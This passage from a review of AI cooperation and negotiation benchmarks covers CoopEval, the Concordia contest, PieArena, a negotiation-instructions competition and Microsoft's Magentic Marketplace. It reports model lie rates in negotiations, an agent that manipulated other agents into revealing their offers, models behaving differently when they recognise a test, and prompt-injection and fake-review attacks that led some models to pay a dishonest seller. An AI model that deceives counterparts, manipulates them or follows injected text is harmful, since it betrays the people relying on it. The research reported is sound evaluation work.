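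Chatbot Arena is also an odd measure of general capability, because it records which answers people prefer. Scores on *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, correlate at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, at 0.71 with Chatbot Arena and at 0.48 with a mathematics test. *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of models as office assistants, has a rank correlation of 0.74 with Chatbot Arena and over 0.9 with MMLU-Pro. A cooperation score that correlates weakly with Arena ratings might therefore correlate substantially with a different measure of general capability.

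A larger experiment suggests that it might. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 models solve small mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. In pairs, each agent saw only half of the squares, and both had to agree on every move. Almost all the models did worse in pairs. In one failed pair, one agent gave locations as row then column and the other read them as column then row. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering still tended to do better, with exceptions such as grok-3, which did worse than the smaller grok-3-mini. Davidson and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that collaboration is a distinct kind of capability. But a drop that affected every model equally would leave their ranking unchanged, and collaboration scores would add nothing to the prediction.

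Both experiments also rely on self-play, in which a system works with copies of itself, so o3's score in the costless-help office describes a company staffed entirely by o3. Davidson and colleagues also tried cross-play, which pairs different models, and found that the result depended heavily on which agent spoke first. When a stronger model handled the opening turns and then handed over to a weaker one, much of the gap closed. A buyer would learn little from a self-play score about how its agent will work with other firms' agents.

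Even a perfect version of the costless-help test would leave open whether its scores predict behavior elsewhere. The scores measure how well the models finish tasks at the fictional company, and the researchers did not compare them with anything that happened outside it. Nobody has recorded, in a form that could be compared with the scores, whether o3's agents hoard information in a real office and o3-mini's don't.

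### Capability and cooperation in CoopEval

The title *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* raises the possibility that capability and cooperation are opposed. Earlier work suggested the same in social dilemmas, where each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary models in these games.

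*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in cross-play and found a different pattern. One of its four games was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The recent models almost always defected, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated regularly, about half the time in three of the four games. According to the conference's lay summary, smarter models tend to behave more selfishly, but one old model behaving differently from five newer ones is weak evidence of a trend.

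It isn't clear that GPT-4o was being generous, either. In some cases it correctly wrote that one action was always better for it, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A test that counts cooperative moves would give it credit whenever the random choice happened to be cooperative.

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that could make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Repetition lets the same two players meet again. Reputation gives players new partners each round and shows them how those partners behaved before. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners behaved. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public, such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated, otherwise defect". Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The researchers proved that rational players can sustain cooperation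 under repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts.

Each score below is a model's average points against all the other models, scaled so that 0 is what each model gets if all defect and 1 is what each gets if all cooperate.

| Rule added | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
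| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 0.78 |

With no added rule, GPT-4o cooperated most and finished last because the other models took advantage of it. It also finished last with mediation and contracts, but because it handled the rules badly. These two rules therefore reward capability, so anyone who measured cooperation by points under contracts would conclude that more capable models cooperate more.

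The ranking of models changes as well. Across the six models, scores with contracts correlate at about −0.76 with scores under the simpler form of reputation. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning was first in one and last in the other. The correlation is very rough, because there are only six models and the margins of error are wide. But it matters for prediction, because a company whose agents work under contracts might need a different benchmark from one whose agents rely on reviews. Averaging the two into one cooperation score could hide what each company wants to know.

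Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. With no added rule, average scores fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o disappeared from the population. With repetition, mediation or contracts, they rose to 0.99 or higher. Even if a benchmark accurately described today's mix of agents, outcomes could change as people chose different agents.

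### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at a major AI conference in 2024, tested cooperation with strangers (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Entrants built agents for five kinds of text-based situation, including haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. They could practise on public versions, but the judges scored the agents on 14 new scenarios with partners they had not met.

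Each agent played two roles. As a resident, it made up most of the group and had to keep cooperation going when a few outsiders behaved differently. As a visitor, it was in the minority and had to work out how the others did things. Its score depended on how many players ended up cooperating.

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour were among the hardest. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during practice, so some teams may have tuned their agents to the public scenarios. This is a reason to trust scores with unfamiliar partners more than scores with familiar ones. Testing agents with unfamiliar partners is the contest's main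 advantage over the costless-help office.

Concordia cannot show whether cooperation is distinct from a model's general capability, because every team had to use the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. Teams could change only the surrounding software, such as an agent's memory or the steps it followed before acting. The organisers required a single model to keep the contest fair.

The same restriction would help a study of whether contest scores predict performance on a real job. If all 25 agents run on one model, differences in model ability cannot explain why some do the job better, so any link between contest scores and job performance would have to come from the added software. Some of that software might help with every task, so a researcher would still need to test the agents on solo tasks. Nobody appears to have tested the contest's agents outside the contest.

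### The case against toy games

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli gives four reasons for thinking that experiments like the prisoner's dilemma cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Tilli works at the foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

1. Simple games leave out most of what makes real situations hard. Making them more complicated blurs the line between cooperation and general reasoning ability.
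2. Current agents respond strongly to wording and context. They have probably also met the famous games in their training data.
3. Many agents are not very good at pursuing goals. An agent that cooperates because it hasn't understood its own interests may give false reassurance.
4. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

There is good evidence for the second. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports experiments on four models in which changing how the instructions describe the prisoner's dilemma produced statistically significant differences in cooperation rates. The costless-help office is similarly sensitive. Its instructions include a board showing every agent's revenue, which invites comparison. Hiding the board along with other shared information raised GPT-4.1-mini's output by 114% and lowered Claude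 Sonnet 4's by 15%.

GPT-4o's random moves in CoopEval are an example of the third problem, though newer models seem less prone to it. Tewolde and colleagues found that most of the decisions they examined rested at least partly on self-interest. An agent that defects because it has worked out that defecting gives it a higher payoff is at least responding meaningfully to the game.

Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents that lead to good or bad outcomes when they interact. The 27 properties fall under five headings: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, handling of social norms, and strategic ability. They include spite, keeping promises even when that leaves the agent worse off, and how easily others can exploit the agent. One line of research would measure how far an agent has each property, using many different tasks so that the result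 doesn't depend on one wording. Another would establish how each property affects interactions between agents.

The second line of research needs outcomes, just as a cooperation benchmark does. If the only available outcomes come from simulated games, Tilli's objections to the games also apply to the evidence that a property matters. And with 27 candidate predictors and a few dozen systems, some predictors will appear to predict an outcome by chance. But a single property, such as keeping promises, has a practical advantage over an overall cooperation score, because it is much easier to say which real records should reflect it, for example the share of an agent's agreed deliveries that arrive.

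### What controlled games can still do

Tilli accepts that simulations are useful for testing hypotheses about properties, which is what games do best. Yadav and colleagues could attribute most of o3's failure to its replies because they could automate the replies and change nothing else. Researchers could not do that with a real company's email. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, makes a similar case for CoopEval, which changes the rules while keeping the models and games fixed. A designer choosing between contracts and a review system needs to know which works better, and that comparison might carry over to a real market even if the scores do not. Tewolde cautions that the results apply to particular versions of the rules, and plans to repeat the comparison in richer settings.

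Games could also predict how systems will behave if the ranking of the systems carries over, as it did with the rebuilt ImageNet. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) comes closest to testing whether it does. The study used measures of how models cooperate to predict how well teams of them do scientific work. It covered 41 models from 12 families, five times as many models as the costless-help experiment, and controlled for three general scores: MMLU-Pro, a test of following instructions, and a set of mathematics problems. This is nearly the design that a claim of incremental validity requires.

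The controls have a weakness that could favour the cooperation measures. Some of the 41 entries are the same model in two modes, reasoning at length and answering directly, and the researchers gave both modes the same MMLU-Pro score. If reasoning at length improves a team's scientific work, that control misses the difference, and the effect could be wrongly attributed to a cooperation measure that happens to track it. The researchers also ran the workflows themselves, with no laboratory or customer waiting for the results, although the workflows are a better proxy than another round of the prisoner's dilemma.

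## Negotiation contests: deal scores and counterpart impressions

Unlike the agents in the costless-help office, who lost nothing by sharing, negotiators usually give something up, because they have to cooperate to reach a deal and also compete over who gets more out of it. The agreed terms translate directly into money or points, so a contest between AI negotiators can easily produce thousands of outcomes. Some contests also record the impression each agent left on the other side.

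### Reservation prices, joint surplus and value claimed

The $100 and $70 limits in the earlier example are reservation prices, beyond which a negotiator would rather walk away. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of haggling AI agents, gives the general formula. If the buyer's reservation price is *v*_B, the seller's is *v*_S and they agree on price *p*, the buyer gains *v*_B − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *v*_S. Adding the two gains cancels the price, so the joint surplus is *v*_B − *v*_S at any agreed price.

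A reservation price often comes from what a negotiator could get elsewhere. If another shop sells the same item for $100, the buyer has no reason to pay more. Negotiation researchers call this outside option a BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

When price is the only issue, the two sides can only divide the joint surplus or lose all of it by failing to agree. A second issue lets them increase the surplus. For example, if delivery by Friday is worth an extra $12 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra $4, agreeing to it adds $8 to the joint surplus.

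| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $80, ordinary delivery | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| $86, delivery by Friday | $26 | $12 | $38 |

Both sides prefer the last deal, although the buyer pays more. A pair that settles for ordinary delivery captures 30/38, or 0.79, of the available joint surplus. To find the better deal, each side has to learn what the other cares about, which is the part of negotiating that looks most like cooperation.

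### A competition between sets of instructions

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for an AI negotiator and set the resulting agents against one another. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to MIT Sloan, where some of the team work. Of the 278 participants, 254 took part in a preliminary round and 197 in the final. They practised by haggling over a used lamp, and the preliminary round then tested their agents on the sale of a used table. In the final, the agents negotiated the purchase of a chair, a rental agreement between landlord and tenant, and the terms of a job offer. Price was the only issue in the chair negotiation, while the other two had several issues to trade against one another.

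The researchers collected 180,098 negotiations, which is the total if every agent met every other agent twice in each case, presumably once in each role (254 × 253 for the table, plus 197 × 196 for each of the three final cases).

They scored agents on four things:

- **Value claimed** was the agent's gain over its BATNA when only price was at stake, and its own points in the other two cases. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if there was no deal.
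- **Value created** was the sum of both sides' points, which measures joint surplus.
- **Subjective value** was the counterpart's opinion of the encounter, from a standard questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, and satisfaction with the outcome and the process.
- **Efficiency** was the number of messages needed to reach agreement, with fewer counting as better.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues chose it partly because it followed instructions faithfully in pilot tests and was cheap. A thousand negotiations over the chair cost about $0.39, compared with $4.89 on the larger GPT-4o. They also kept the randomness of its replies low so that differences in results would mostly reflect what people had written.

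As in the Concordia contest, the shared model gives every agent the same underlying capability, but what entrants add to it can still make an agent more competent in general. The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue cases followed instructions to prepare before it spoke. It analysed its role, ranked its priorities, set a range of acceptable prices and considered what the other side probably wanted, without revealing the analysis. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and second for the impression it left. Telling a small model to think first would probably help it with a spreadsheet too, so the competition can't show how much of this agent's success came from skill with others.

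Holding the model fixed also removes what may be the larger source of variation. Anthropic varied both the model and the instructions in *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of its employees, and the model had the larger effect on negotiating outcomes.

### What warmth and dominance predicted

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly, being sympathetic and showing understanding of the other side's needs. They used warmth and dominance together to predict the results of each negotiation.

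Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often in every type of case and left better impressions. In the multi-issue cases, they also earned more points and created more joint value. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, the warmer agents earned fewer points and did not create significantly more joint value. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal.

Suppose a warm agent closes nine of ten negotiations and gains $12 each time, for a total of $108, while a tougher agent closes six and gains $16 each time, for a total of $96. The tougher agent gains more per deal but less overall. Comparing only completed deals can also mislead, because the warm agent may save difficult negotiations in which there was little to gain. Those deals would lower its average even if it bargained just as hard as the tougher agent in all the others.

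A higher warmth score therefore predicts more points or fewer, depending on whether the researcher counts failed negotiations. A firm that relies on a single supplier would want them counted, because it loses a lot if talks collapse. A firm with dozens of interchangeable suppliers might care more about the price in each deal. Emotional intelligence, as measured by tests, can similarly help in some jobs and hurt in others.

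Of the competition's measures, the counterpart's impression comes closest to showing whether anyone would want to deal with the agent again. But the counterparts were AI agents running on GPT-4o-mini. To check their ratings, the researchers also had people negotiate with the agents and fill in the same questionnaire. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.54, so the AI counterparts' impressions account for about 29% of the variation in people's. At the time of the preprint, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, or about eight per finalist if spread evenly. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking needed at least 100 per agent.

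One entrant's instructions manipulated the other agents into disclosing the offers they were prepared to make. The agent became one of the best at claiming value, but it was in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the trick would not work on people. Part of the agent's high score therefore reflects a weakness in its opponents, and could disappear against a different model or a person.

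### Joint surplus in PieArena

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the model. It used cases adapted from an MBA negotiation course at an American business school. In each case, two sides with private information and preferences exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds and either agree on a contract or fall back on their BATNAs.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether each of 326 chat models could reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed and could complete a job negotiation with a valid contract. After these and other checks, 13 models remained, which produced over 25,000 transcripts. This screening makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes many weak models, which tends to reduce the correlation between negotiation scores and general capability.

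To measure cooperation, Zhu and colleagues had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself, 20 times in each version of the software. They scored each pair by its joint surplus, normalised so that the maximum was 1. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated the same case and averaged 0.874. The second column gives the models' scores with added planning software, which prompts an agent to track what each side wants and to set a goal and tactics for each round.

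| Negotiator | Model alone | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.842 | 0.934 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |
| Students (human pairs) | 0.874 | n/a |

GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, whether or not it used the planning software. Without the software, Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students, even though it was one of the strongest models available at the time. With the software, its average rose to 0.903, slightly but not significantly above the students' average.

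### Why the score belongs to a system

Claude Opus 4.5 was the model in both columns, so 0.800 and 0.903 are scores for whole systems, not measures of the model's own ability to cooperate. The gain of 0.103 is larger than the gap between the model alone and the students. A firm that rejected Opus 4.5 because of the lower score, then bought a competing model and added its own planning software, would have judged Opus 4.5 without the kind of software the firm went on to use.

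Small software details can affect a negotiation score. PieArena requires an agent to state the final deal in a set format and counts a negotiation without a verified agreement as no deal. When Zhu and colleagues paired different models, Opus 4.5's output was valid only 68.3% of the time. It often added explanations to an otherwise correct contract. A program that stripped out the extra text might raise its score without changing how it bargained.

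The planning software changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. Across the eight models in the table, it shrank the gap between the best and worst from 0.206 to 0.110, but the rank correlation between scores with and without planning is about 0.88. If that held generally, a benchmark of bare models would still be a fair guide to which would negotiate best with a planner. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from planning, while the rest gained 0.077 or more. As a result, GPT-5.2 scores higher than Grok-3 without the planner and lower with it.

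Planning software also complicates a test of incremental validity, as the two reasoning modes did in the study of teams doing scientific work. If the cooperation scores come from models with the software and the general capability scores from models without it, researchers may mistake the effect of better general planning for an effect of cooperation.

Zhu and colleagues also paired different models, and used the difference in their shares of the surplus to estimate each model's bargaining skill. For model *i* against model *j*, the expected difference in shares is *g*(θᵢ − θⱼ + first-speaker effect + scenario effect), where θ is skill and *g* is an S-shaped function. The first-speaker and scenario terms keep a model from looking skilled just because it spoke first or the case favoured its side. GPT-5 ranked first. Its score here measures how much of the surplus it took when facing other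 models, whereas its self-play score measured how much surplus two copies of it found together.

### Agents against business students

In the remaining 144 of PieArena's 167 human sessions, students negotiated with GPT-5. In 89 of these, students sold it a property, and price was the only issue. In a balanced subset of 68, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint surplus on average. Its advantage was significant with and without planning software, and the software did not significantly increase its share.

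However, GPT-5 always played the buyer. If the case favoured the buyer, some of GPT-5's advantage would come from the role, and there is no baseline for checking this because no students negotiated the case with one another. Roles can affect results. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Pro reached a deal in 96.7% of its negotiations as a buyer and 91.7% as a seller.

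In the other 55 sessions, students negotiated a seven-issue hiring case as their final assignment, and they took both roles. They had just completed a semester of negotiation teaching and had been coached on this type of case. GPT-5 had the planning software. In the balanced subset of 40 sessions, students took 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or outperforms trained students. The price case supports this better than the hiring case, where 40 negotiations are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the students.

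These sessions are still more useful for prediction than a contest between copies of one model, because an agent that deals with the public will negotiate with people. But GPT-5 was the only model tested. To rank systems by how well they negotiate with people, researchers would need to include many systems in the same sessions.

### Lying and reputation

PieArena also measured how often agents lied while negotiating. Gemini-3-Pro's lie rate was about 39.9%, GPT-5.2's was 33.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 31.7% and Grok-4's was 11.3%. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6.4% in the multi-issue cases to 46.8% in the price-only cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents negotiating only about price have little to argue with except claims that nobody can check, such as an outside offer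 or an urgent deadline.

Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. A one-unit increase in the difference between two agents' lie rates was associated with a share 3.23 percentage points larger. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap in lie rates between Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 would correspond to less than one percentage point. The association is statistically significant but too small to explain much of who wins.

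Reputation scores ranged from the mid 0.5s for ERNIE-4.5 to about 0.65 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5. A one-unit advantage in reputation was associated with a 22.79-point smaller share of the surplus, so the gap of about 0.1 between the highest and lowest models corresponds to only about two points. GPT-5 nonetheless had one of the best reputations and the highest estimated bargaining skill. This may be because whoever takes more in a single negotiation looks worse, while a better negotiator can take more and still leave a good impression across many negotiations. The preparation-minded agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition also took more and left a good impression.

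In both contests, the agents negotiate once, so a lie has no consequences after the deal is signed and a good impression brings no repeat business. Reputation would matter much more if they met again. Vaccaro and colleagues name the one-time format as a limitation and expect that warmth may matter more, or differently, in repeated dealings. A low lie rate could therefore help a company whose suppliers talk to each other, even if it doesn't help in a contest. A cooperation score might predict this benefit when a general capability score doesn't, but the contests can't measure it.

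### Whether more capable models negotiate better

If more capable models always negotiated better, a negotiation score would mostly repeat a general capability score. PieArena's results are mixed. The newer OpenAI models did better than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 got its sums right 99.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4.1. But Grok-3, which got them right only 15.3% of the time, created more joint surplus with planning software than GPT-5.2, which always got them right.

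Other studies also disagree, partly because they measure different things. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which weaker selling agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and reported that better models do not negotiate better.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives a possible reason for the conflict. In its simulated supply-chain deals, GPT-4o-mini had a higher expected profit as a buyer than the far more capable GPT-5.2 ($2,782 against $2,059). GPT-4o-mini bargained aggressively, making irrational deals 11.8% of the time and failing to reach a deal 15.4% of the time, but its gains in the other negotiations more than made up for this. According to the study, greater capability leads to balanced outcomes rather than ones that favour the agent's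 own side.

A buyer's profit and the joint surplus are therefore different criteria, and general capability could predict one well and the other badly. The split of the surplus also depended on how the researchers set up the case. When they increased the available surplus, the buyers' average share rose from 39.9% to 52.7%, although the agents were about as good at finding efficient deals as before. A ranking by joint surplus may therefore carry over to new cases more easily than a ranking by value claimed.

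### A benchmark that ranked models inconsistently

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) checked whether an earlier benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues could rank models at all. In the benchmark's standard game, six parties negotiate over five issues, such as how tall to build a tower. Each party has a secret scoring table and a minimum acceptable score. After 24 rounds, the leading party proposes a final deal, which succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including both parties with a veto.

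All five versions of the game involved a construction project, and the original study had reported results on all of them only for GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three other models on every version and found their relative performance inconsistent. They concluded that the evidence did not support using the benchmark to compare models objectively. Both studies did find that models can follow instructions to be greedy or obstructive, and that this harms the group.

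Some of the problems were in the code. When a model left out a required marker in its reply, the software could show its private notes to the other parties, and the benchmark counted this as a leak by the model. The evaluation also lowered the leading party's minimum by 10 points out of 100, which made success easier, and used an earlier deal when the party failed to propose a valid one at the end. Errors like these lower weaker models' scores for poor formatting or raise them by counting deals the models never finished.

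The benchmark also uses few runs. If a model succeeds in half of its 20 games, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 28% to 72%, so chance could easily reverse the order of two fairly different models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) responded to the reproduction by running its own negotiation experiments on two models instead of one, which provides a check on whether a finding holds up but not a ranking.

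A benchmark can predict a real-world ranking only if its own ranking is stable. If that ranking changes between two games about building projects, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a company buying steel.

### Deal scores as proxies

The strongest reason for caution about all of these scores is that the case instructions set the payoffs. A job candidate in the competition gets points for the terms, but the job is not real. PieArena assumes that a person's preferences add up as points across the issues. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often have trouble stating what they want, and that their preferences may not add up so simply. An agent that is excellent at maximising a given table of points could still do badly for a principal who has not expressed their preferences that way.

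Deal scores are therefore proxies for a real-world criterion, but they could be useful in a first study of incremental validity. A researcher could take scores from a different test, such as the costless-help office, and check whether adding them to a measure of general capability better predicts the joint surplus that systems create in business-school cases. A positive result would show that the test predicts something beyond itself and would justify the expense of looking for real deals. The test and the deals would need to be separate, because one negotiation benchmark might predict another only because both reward the same tricks.

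Such a study would depend more on the number of systems than on the number of negotiations. On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that Yale researchers had analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The report names neither the models nor the winner. If the researchers spread the negotiations evenly over the ten possible pairs, each pair would have met 1,500 times, enough to estimate very precisely how often each model wins. But a correlation across the five models would have only five data points. Even if negotiation scores correlated at 0.90 with some outcome, the 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.99.

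By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.30 would have an interval from about −0.30 to 0.73 with PieArena's 13 models, and from 0.17 to 0.42 with the competition's 197 finalists. Those finalists are the best sample in this literature for detecting a modest effect, but a study would also need an outcome beyond the simulated cases, such as what happens when the same sets of instructions negotiate over goods that people actually want to keep or sell.

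## Magentic Marketplace and other simulated agent markets

Researchers have built simulated markets in which AI agents acting as buyers must find sellers, choose which to contact and judge whether their claims are true. A negotiation contest, by contrast, starts with a buyer and a seller already in conversation. The simulated markets are therefore closer to real trade, although the goods and the money are still imaginary.

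### How Magentic Marketplace works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. The businesses are Mexican restaurants or, in a second version, building contractors. Agents can search, send text messages, propose orders, pay, and check for new messages.

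Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches and gets a list of names and short descriptions. It messages some of the restaurants to ask about prices and music, and they reply with proposals. The agent then pays for one.

The customer's gain, or utility, is *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items, so if the flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with seating and music gives a utility of $12. Paying $9 at one without music gives −$9, because the whole order then counts as worthless.

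Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. It leaves out the businesses' gains, so if a customer pays a restaurant $2 more, the score falls by $2 even though the restaurant gains $2. The score is therefore closer to value claimed by customers than to joint surplus.

### Welfare and the number of options

In one condition, the software gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses at the start, and the strongest models came close to the best possible welfare. In a more realistic condition, agents wrote their own search queries and read through pages of ten results. The leading commercial models still did better than choosing at random among restaurants with the right menu, or choosing the cheapest of those restaurants without checking amenities.

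Bansal and colleagues then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, and every model did worse. Microsoft's web summary of the research, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate totals for the restaurant market, where the optimum was about $2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 | 91%, falling to 50% |
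| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 84%, falling to 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 82%, falling to 27% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | 77%, falling to 61% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 70%, falling to 66% |

(The summary's text puts GPT-5's final total at $1,400, but its chart shows about $1,100, which agrees with the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report.)

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the exception, sending over 100 messages per customer at the highest limit, but its welfare still fell. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its drop may be weak evidence of how it would do with more reasoning.

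Every shopping platform has to choose how many results to return, and that choice changes the ranking of the models. GPT-5 goes from first to fourth and GPT-4o from last to second. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, or 0.1 if the higher figure for GPT-5 is used. A benchmark that predicted welfare well on a platform that returns three results could fail to predict it on one that returns a hundred.

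### First offers and dishonest sellers

Every model that completed purchases strongly favoured the first proposal it received. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o accepted the first proposal 100% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3%, Gemini-2.5-Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, 80%. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's 60% in the contractor market. Taking the first of several equally good offers does the buyer no harm, but in a real market this bias would reward sellers for being fast rather than for making the best offer.

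These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 choices. For 12 out of 15, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 96%, which is too wide to separate most of the models. The rates are also all high, so there is little variation between models for a benchmark to predict.

The models varied much more in how well they resisted manipulation. The researchers planted false claims in some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. They also tried prompt injection, text written to look like instructions to the AI reading it. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, another small open model, sent all their payments to the dishonest seller under some of the injections. GPT-4o had handled long lists of options best, so a single welfare score from an honest market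 would have hidden its main weakness.

Bansal and colleagues generated all the customers, menus and prices, and did not compare the results with sales in a real market. Microsoft describes the setup as a useful starting point that is "not intended to be definitive".

### Why market outcomes make attractive criteria

A lucky opening offer can decide one negotiation, but a total over 100 customers averages out much of that luck. People who have never heard of the benchmark can also understand a result measured in money. A market total includes losses that a two-party test can't measure, such as worthwhile trades that never happened because nobody found the right seller. In a simulation, the researcher also knows the best possible result.

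However, a real customer's preferences exist before anyone measures them, while a simulation's designer has to invent its customers' preferences. For example, the designers chose to value each order at twice its average price. Suppose ten customers each want an order with an average price of $20, and both of the agents below always pay $18.

| Agent | Correct purchases | Wrong purchases | Welfare if an order is worth $40 | Welfare if an order is worth $30 |
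|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8 | 2 | $140 | $60 |
| Cautious | 6 | 0 | $132 | $72 |

The quick agent wins if an order is worth twice the average price, but the cautious agent wins if it is worth one and a half times that price, even though neither agent's behaviour changes.

The way an agent receives its user's preferences also affects how much it reveals. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones for consumers with spending limits from $50 to $500. In one version, the agent was given the limit as a number and told to keep it secret. In the other, it was given only a description of the person, such as a consultant who takes long flights. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the limit. When the true limit rose by $100, the estimate rose by $21 if the agent had the number and by $100 if it had the description. People are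 likely to describe themselves when they delegate their shopping, so a simulated market that gives agents secret numbers may understate how much sellers can learn and how much they can charge.

### How disclosure changes the ranking

Magentic Marketplace controlled how many sellers an agent could see. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied how much agents knew about one another while keeping the models, instructions and trading rules the same. It tested ten models, each trading with copies of itself, in three settings.

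The most striking results come from double auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one item. The buyers submit bids and the sellers submit asking prices, simultaneously and only once. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

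With coarse information, agents knew only the rankings of who valued the item most and who had the lowest costs. With full information, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The realised gains for five of the models, as a share of the maximum, were as follows.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
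| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Sonnet 5 is last of the five with coarse information and first with full information.

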